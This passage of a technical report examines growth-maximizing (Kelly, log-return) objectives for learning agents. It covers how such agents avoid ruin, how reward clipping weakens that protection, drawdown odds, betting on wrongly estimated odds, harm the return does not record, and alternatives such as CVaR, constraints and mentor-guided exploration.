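Cart-pole could provide both. Suppose the agent can drive slowly or fast, and the simulation puts the pole back up after each fall. In the compounding version, driving slowly adds 1% to the agent's wealth per step and driving fast adds 2%, but each fall costs 60% of its wealth. In the additive version, the agent gains 1 or 2 points per step and loses 60 points per fall. The table gives results calculated for this report.

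| | Slow | Fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a fall per step | 0.5% | 2% |
| Growth of expected wealth per step | 0.70% | 0.78% |
| Time-average growth per step | 0.54% | 0.15% |
| Median after 1,000 steps, starting with 100 | about 21,500 | about 440 |
| Average points per step, additive version | 0.70 | 0.80 |

An agent that maximizes growth should drive slowly when gains compound and fast when they are additive. An agent that drives slowly in both versions of the task is just cautious. If a method raises scores equally in both without changing how the agent drives, it has made learning easier.

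Wealth is observable in this task, so researchers could also train an agent on log returns and see how close the other methods come to matching it. They would need to train many agents independently, test them over long runs, and report the median and growth rate as well as the mean. The natural baseline would be an agent trained on raw wealth with the same algorithm.

A measure of how non-ergodic a task is would extend this test beyond a single pair. Baumann and colleagues list such a measure as an open problem, because nobody can yet say how non-ergodic the usual benchmarks are. One option is the growth that an agent loses by maximizing expected return. This loss is 5.9 percentage points per round in the coin toss, about 0.4 points per step in the compounding cart-pole, and zero in the additive version. If the growth argument is right, the benefit of these methods should increase with this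 loss and disappear where it is zero.

However, calculating it requires knowing the best policy for each objective, which is realistic only in small tasks. In larger ones, researchers could run a single policy many times and compare the growth of average wealth with the average growth of individual runs. That comparison fails where it matters most, because the samples miss the rare runs that account for most of the mean. For example, estimating the gap from the 10,000 players in Collins's first simulation of the coin toss would give about 5 percentage points per round after 1,000 rounds, half the true value.

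## Are growth-maximizing agents less likely to be ruined?

An agent that maximizes growth and knows the odds is much less likely to lose everything than one that maximizes expected wealth. A total loss is final because an agent with nothing left can't place another bet. A growth-maximizing agent can still lose most of its wealth, but it would have something left to rebuild from. It also has no reason to avoid harm that doesn't affect its wealth. For example, injuring a pedestrian is as irreversible as bankruptcy but may barely change an account balance.

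### The logarithm of zero

Suppose a bet takes all of an agent's wealth with probability $q$ and otherwise multiplies it by $1+G$. The expected log return is

$$(1-q)\ln(1+G)+q\ln 0=-\infty$$

for any $q$ above zero, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. No gain can make up for this, so the agent refuses the bet. An agent that maximizes expected wealth accepts a 1% chance of total loss as soon as the gain exceeds about 1%.

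Maximizing growth protects an agent only against losing exactly everything. For an even-money bet that wins 99.9% of the time, the Kelly fraction is $2\times0.999-1$, so a growth maximizer stakes 99.8% of its wealth. If it loses, it needs nine wins in a row to get back to where it was.

An agent that uses the exact logarithm also can't compare two actions that both carry some risk of total loss. Whether the risk is 1% or one in a billion, the action's value is minus infinity. Since almost every real-world action carries some such risk, the agent may be unable to rank its actions at all.

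Ziemba points out that a Kelly bettor who doesn't borrow can't go bankrupt if money is infinitely divisible. If there is a smallest unit and the bettor rounds stakes down, the worst outcome is to have one unit left and stop betting. By the definition used here, that is still ruin because the bettor can't recover. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, calls the risk negligible if the smallest allowed bet is small relative to the starting money.

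### How training weakens the protection

A learning algorithm can't average rewards of minus infinity, so programmers replace them with finite values, for example by adding a small constant to wealth before taking the logarithm or by clipping the reward at a minimum value. With either change, a large enough possible gain can outweigh the risk of losing everything. The table, calculated for this report, shows how large the gain has to be before an agent with 100 units accepts a single bet with a 1% chance of total loss.

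| Treatment of total loss | Reward for losing everything | Gain that makes the bet acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact logarithm | $-\infty$ | none |
| Floor of $10^{-8}$ units | −23.0 | 26% |
| Floor of 0.01 units | −9.2 | 9.8% |
| Clipped at −5 | −5 | 5.2% |
| Clipped at −1 | −1 | 1.0% |

Making the floor a million times smaller raises the required gain only from about 10% to 26%. An agent that accepts such a bet every round has a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds.

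There are still good reasons to limit the penalty. Zarov and colleagues found that even attempts that only came close to ruin received penalties at least ten times larger than the harshest penalty a standard algorithm gives. They set the lower limit of their bounded reward to match that algorithm's.

A long horizon restores some of the protection, because a ruined agent also misses all later growth. In the coin toss, 1,000 more rounds at the Kelly fraction add about 6.2 to log wealth. If an agent with rewards clipped at −1 counts this growth in full, the smallest gain for which it accepts the risk of ruin rises from 1% to 7.6%. With a discount factor of 0.99, later growth adds only 0.62, and the smallest acceptable gain is below 2%.

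The agent may also never encounter the danger during training. Suppose a bet pays 10% of the stake in almost every round but costs 1,000 times the stake once in a million rounds. An agent that knows this has to stake less than 0.1% of its wealth, however rare the loss is, because a larger stake could wipe it out. But there is a 99% chance that 10,000 training rounds will include no such loss. An agent trained without seeing the loss would see only gains, so it would stake as much as it could.

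Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner (2017), in *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative*, compare these two calculations, one using an assumed probability distribution and the other a sample drawn from it. They show that the optimal bet can be zero under the full distribution but positive under the sample. They prefer the sample-based result and call the rejected bets "golden" opportunities. Taking such bets is reasonable for someone who will play 100 rounds of the example above, since the chance of the large loss is then only 0.01%, but over a million rounds that chance is 63% and the caution is justified.

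### How far wealth falls along the way

An agent that never loses everything can still lose a lot. There is a simple rule for how likely this is if returns change continuously and the agent keeps adjusting its bet. Let the bet have a drift of $m$ and a volatility of $s$, so that the Kelly fraction is $m/s^2$. If the agent bets a share $c$ of the Kelly fraction, its log wealth has a drift $\mu$ and a variance $v$ per unit of time of

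$$\mu=\frac{m^2}{s^2}\left(c-\frac{c^2}{2}\right),\qquad v=\frac{m^2}{s^2}\,c^2 .$$

The next step is to find a power of wealth, $W^{-a}$, whose expected value stays constant. It changes at a relative rate of $-a\mu+\tfrac12a^2v$, which is zero if

$$a=\frac{2\mu}{v}=\frac2c-1 .$$

Let starting wealth be 1, so that $W^{-a}$ also starts at 1. If $c$ is below 2, wealth grows in the long run. So the agent either falls to some fraction $x$ of its starting wealth at some point, or it never does and its wealth grows without limit. At the moment it falls to $x$, the value of $W^{-a}$ is $x^{-a}$. If it never falls that far, $W^{-a}$ tends to 0. The expected value must still be 1, so the probability $P$ of ever falling to $x$ satisfies $P\,x^{-a}=1$, and therefore

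$$P=x^{2/c-1}.$$

Thorp gives this formula and shows that the agent keeps a share $c(2-c)$ of the maximum growth rate if uninvested money earns no interest. The table below uses both formulas.

| Share of the Kelly fraction | Share of maximum growth | Chance of ever falling to half | Chance of ever falling to a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 44% | 0.8% | 0.00001% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
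| 0.75 | 94% | 31% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 79% | 46% |
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

An agent that bets the full Kelly fraction has a 1 in 2 chance of losing half its starting wealth at some point. Betting half as much reduces that chance to 1 in 8 and lowers the growth rate by a quarter. Thorp reports that most gamblers and investors he knew of strongly preferred this tradeoff. Betting one and a half times the Kelly fraction gives the same growth rate as betting half the Kelly fraction, but with a far higher chance of a deep loss.

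The rule is close to exact for the coin toss, even though wealth there changes in jumps. By this report's calculation, the chance of wealth ever halving is between 45% and 50% at the Kelly fraction of 0.25, and between 10.7% and 12.5% at half that fraction. If the smallest allowed bet is one unit, an agent can no longer bet the Kelly fraction once it has less than 4 units. An agent that starts with 100 units has about a 4% chance of ever falling that low. An agent that bets half the Kelly fraction can no longer do so below 8 units, but its chance of falling that low is about 0.05%.

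These figures are for falls below the starting wealth, which become less likely as wealth grows, but an agent keeps falling below its peak, the highest wealth it has reached so far. Under the same assumptions, $x^{2/c-1}$ is also the long-run share of time that an agent spends below a fraction $x$ of its peak. A full Kelly bettor therefore spends half of its time below half of its peak, compared with an eighth for a half-Kelly bettor. An owner who checked the account at a random time could easily mistake such a loss for a malfunction.

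Many agents recover, so final results look less alarming. In a larger version of Ziemba's simulation of 700 favourable bets, with 2,000 runs, 7.3% of full Kelly runs ended with less than half their starting money. With half the stakes this fell to 0.75%, and with a quarter it never happened.

The formula fails if prices jump while the agent is using borrowed money. Thorp estimates that the growth-optimal investment in Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, would have been 6.2 times the investor's own money, but advises against investing that much. In October 1987 the American stock market fell by 23% in one day. A fall of that size would wipe out anyone who had invested more than about 4.3 times their own money. The continuous model doesn't include such days, so wealth never reaches zero in it and the logarithm doesn't penalize the risk of ruin.

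### Betting on the wrong odds

All of this assumes that the agent knows the odds. In the coin toss, an agent that believes heads has probability $p$ will stake

$$F=\frac{p}{0.4}-\frac{1-p}{0.5}=4.5p-2 ,$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Every percentage point of error in $p$ therefore shifts the stake by 4.5 points. The table, calculated for this report, shows what happens if the coin is actually fair.

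| Believed chance of heads | Stake | Actual growth per round | Actual growth at half that stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 0.025 | 0.12% | 0.06% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.62% | 0.47% |
| 55% | 0.475 | 0.12% | 0.62% |
| 60% | 0.70 | −1.4% | 0.52% |
| 65% | 0.925 | −4.1% | 0.17% |

Growth turns negative above a stake of 0.5, which the agent reaches when it believes heads has a probability of 55.6%. An agent that underestimates its chances misses some growth or doesn't bet, but one that overestimates them by six percentage points will eventually lose nearly everything, even though it is trying to maximize growth.

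An error of that size is easy to make. If the agent estimates $p$ from 100 tosses of a fair coin, it has a 13.6% chance of seeing 56 or more heads and choosing a stake with negative growth. Averaged over all the estimates it might form, staking the estimated Kelly fraction gives a growth rate of about 0.22% a round, and staking half of it gives about 0.39%, according to a calculation made for this report. If the agent knew $p$, staking half would be safer but lower growth. Here it improves both safety and growth.

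*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) gives a formula for the best share. Suppose an investor faces many opportunities whose true advantages vary around zero with variance $s^2$, and estimates each of them with an error of variance $\tau^2$. (Advantages are in units of volatility.) If the true advantage is $e$ and the estimate is $\hat e$, betting a share $\varphi$ of the estimated Kelly fraction gives a growth rate of $\varphi\,e\,\hat e-\tfrac12\varphi^2\hat e^2$. Averaged over opportunities and errors, this is

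$$\varphi s^2-\tfrac12\varphi^2\left(s^2+\tau^2\right),$$

which is highest at

$$\varphi=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2}.$$

If the errors are as large as the real differences between opportunities, the best share $\varphi$ is one half, and betting the full estimated fraction gives no growth. With larger errors, full Kelly betting loses money. This share is also the factor by which a Bayesian statistician would shrink the estimate towards zero. An agent that already shrinks its estimates this way doesn't also need to halve its bets to correct for estimation error.

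Other researchers account for uncertainty when choosing bets. Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, notes that using estimates in place of true probabilities leads to overbetting, which increases risk and lowers returns. In that paper, robust optimization, which looks for bets that hold up across a range of plausible probabilities, gave the best results and wagered much less than standard Kelly betting. Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025), in *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, show in a simple model that adding a financial option to the portfolio can make growth-optimal investing robust to estimation errors.

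Thorp expects estimates to be too high more often than too low. A system may look profitable because of luck in past data, and a system that really works attracts competitors. A learning agent has the same problem if it tries many strategies and keeps the one with the best results.

Grady and colleagues tested language models on football betting and gave them all the same objective. They graded each run on a 52-point checklist, which gives one point for Kelly staking and two for betting a fraction of the Kelly stake. About 55% of the runs that scored 5 points or fewer went bankrupt, compared with about 8% of those that scored between 11 and 18. This suggests that careful methods matter more than the stated objective, but it is only a correlation, and better models probably did many things better.

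### Harm that the return doesn't record

Suppose an agent chooses between two routes for a delivery company. The fast route adds 1% to the company's account per trip, but on one trip in 1,000 the vehicle hits a pedestrian, which costs the company 10% of the account. The slow route adds 0.5% and never causes an accident. Growth on the fast route is

$$0.999\ln1.01+0.001\ln0.9\approx0.98\%$$

per trip, almost twice that of the slow route. A growth maximizer therefore drives fast and hits someone about once every 1,000 trips. To make it choose the slow route, an accident would have to cost 99.3% of the account.

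The agent's wealth may not reflect even its own destruction. In most simulations, a crash ends the episode and the agent keeps the wealth it had just before, so its log return stays finite and it loses only its future gains. For example, the delivery robot that crosses a crowd keeps the points from earlier trips when somebody destroys it. A designer who wants the logarithm to prevent crashes has to set wealth to zero when one happens, and then deal with the infinite penalty.

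The risk of losing future rewards can make an agent careful even without a growth objective. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) keeps the ordinary expected return and adds states from which the agent can't recover. The best policy then weighs losses more heavily than equal gains, to a degree that depends on the agent's state, because a loss that brings the agent closer to catastrophe also puts its later rewards at risk. So when an agent trained to maximize growth avoids a fatal state, the growth objective isn't necessarily the reason.

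### Constraints, conditional value at risk and guided exploration

*Safe reinforcement learning* deals with irreversible failure more directly. According to a 2026 overview by Baumann and colleagues, it often aims to maximize a reward without violating safety constraints. A constraint can apply to accidents themselves, regardless of the losses they cause. The table, calculated for this report, compares the two routes under several rules.

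| Rule | Route | Accidents per 10,000 trips | Growth per trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest expected wealth | fast | 10 | 0.98% |
| Highest growth | fast | 10 | 0.98% |
| Best CVaR of one trip's log return, worst 5% | fast | 10 | 0.98% |
| Best CVaR of one trip's log return, worst 1% | slow | 0 | 0.50% |
| Highest growth with at most 1 accident per 10,000 trips | fast on 1 trip in 10 | 1 | 0.55% |
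| Highest growth with no accidents | slow | 0 | 0.50% |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) gives accidents more weight. If the agent averages over only the worst 5% of trips, an accident counts 20 times as much as in the plain average, but the agent still takes the fast route. It switches to the slow route only when it averages over the worst 2.3% or less. Like growth, CVaR is calculated from the account here, so it leaves out any lasting harm to pedestrians. Over 1,000 trips, the fast route multiplies the account by about 11,800 even with five accidents, compared with 147 for the slow route. An agent that applied CVaR to whole runs rather than single trips would therefore drive fast even if it considered only the worst 1% of runs.

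An agent that maximizes CVaR will also risk losing everything for a large enough gain, unless CVaR averages a small enough share of the worst outcomes. For example, if the agent maximizes the average of the worst 5% of outcomes for its wealth after a single bet, it will accept a 1% chance of losing everything when it would otherwise gain more than 25%. If it averages only the worst 1%, it will refuse the bet however large the gain.

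To set a constraint, the designer has to define failure, detect it, and decide how much of it to tolerate. The time horizon matters as much as it does for growth. A limit of one accident per 10,000 trips allows a 63% chance of at least one accident over 10,000 trips. Over an endless run, any fixed risk per trip makes an accident certain. To keep the total risk over 10,000 trips below 1%, the limit would have to be about one accident per million trips.

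Constraints usually apply to an average over many runs, the kind of average Baumann and colleagues warn against. This average isn't misleading for a fatal event, because the event can happen at most once in a run. Its expected number of occurrences per run is therefore its probability, and a few extreme runs can't distort it.

Of the recent risk-sensitive methods described earlier, the 2025 planning method by Marthe and colleagues comes closest to a constraint, because a designer can use it to make falling below a threshold unlikely. The 2026 guarantees by Mirza and colleagues don't cover ruin.

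These rules help only once the agent knows which actions are dangerous. An agent that learns by trial and error may have to make the fatal mistake to find out, which does little harm in a simulation but could do a lot on a street. If it picks a random action in 5% of steps and one of its ten actions is fatal, it has less than a 1% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves a general result about this problem. Under an assumption about the true environment, an agent whose behaviour is guaranteed to approach the best possible in every computable environment will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability one. The agent has to keep trying things to be sure that it isn't missing a better option, and eventually it tries something fatal. Replacing expected return with growth wouldn't help, because the agent would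 still have to discover which actions reduce growth to minus infinity.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that explores by letting a mentor act, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. It is guaranteed only to approach the mentor's performance, but in a simple environment with irreversible failures and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and existing agents with a stronger guarantee. Baumann and colleagues also mention two earlier methods that keep the agent within a region from which it can always recover. If rewards don't compound in that region, ordinary expected return is usually a sound objective. If they do, the agent still needs a log-return reward or something similar to choose its stakes.

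The main experiments on growth-trained agents, by Baumann and colleagues, Sheng and Baumann, and Verbruggen and colleagues, didn't measure whether these agents end in ruin less often than agents trained with constraints, CVaR or a mentor. The 2026 overview mentions no such comparison either. Making one would need far more test runs than these papers used, because even if none of 100 runs ended in ruin, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.
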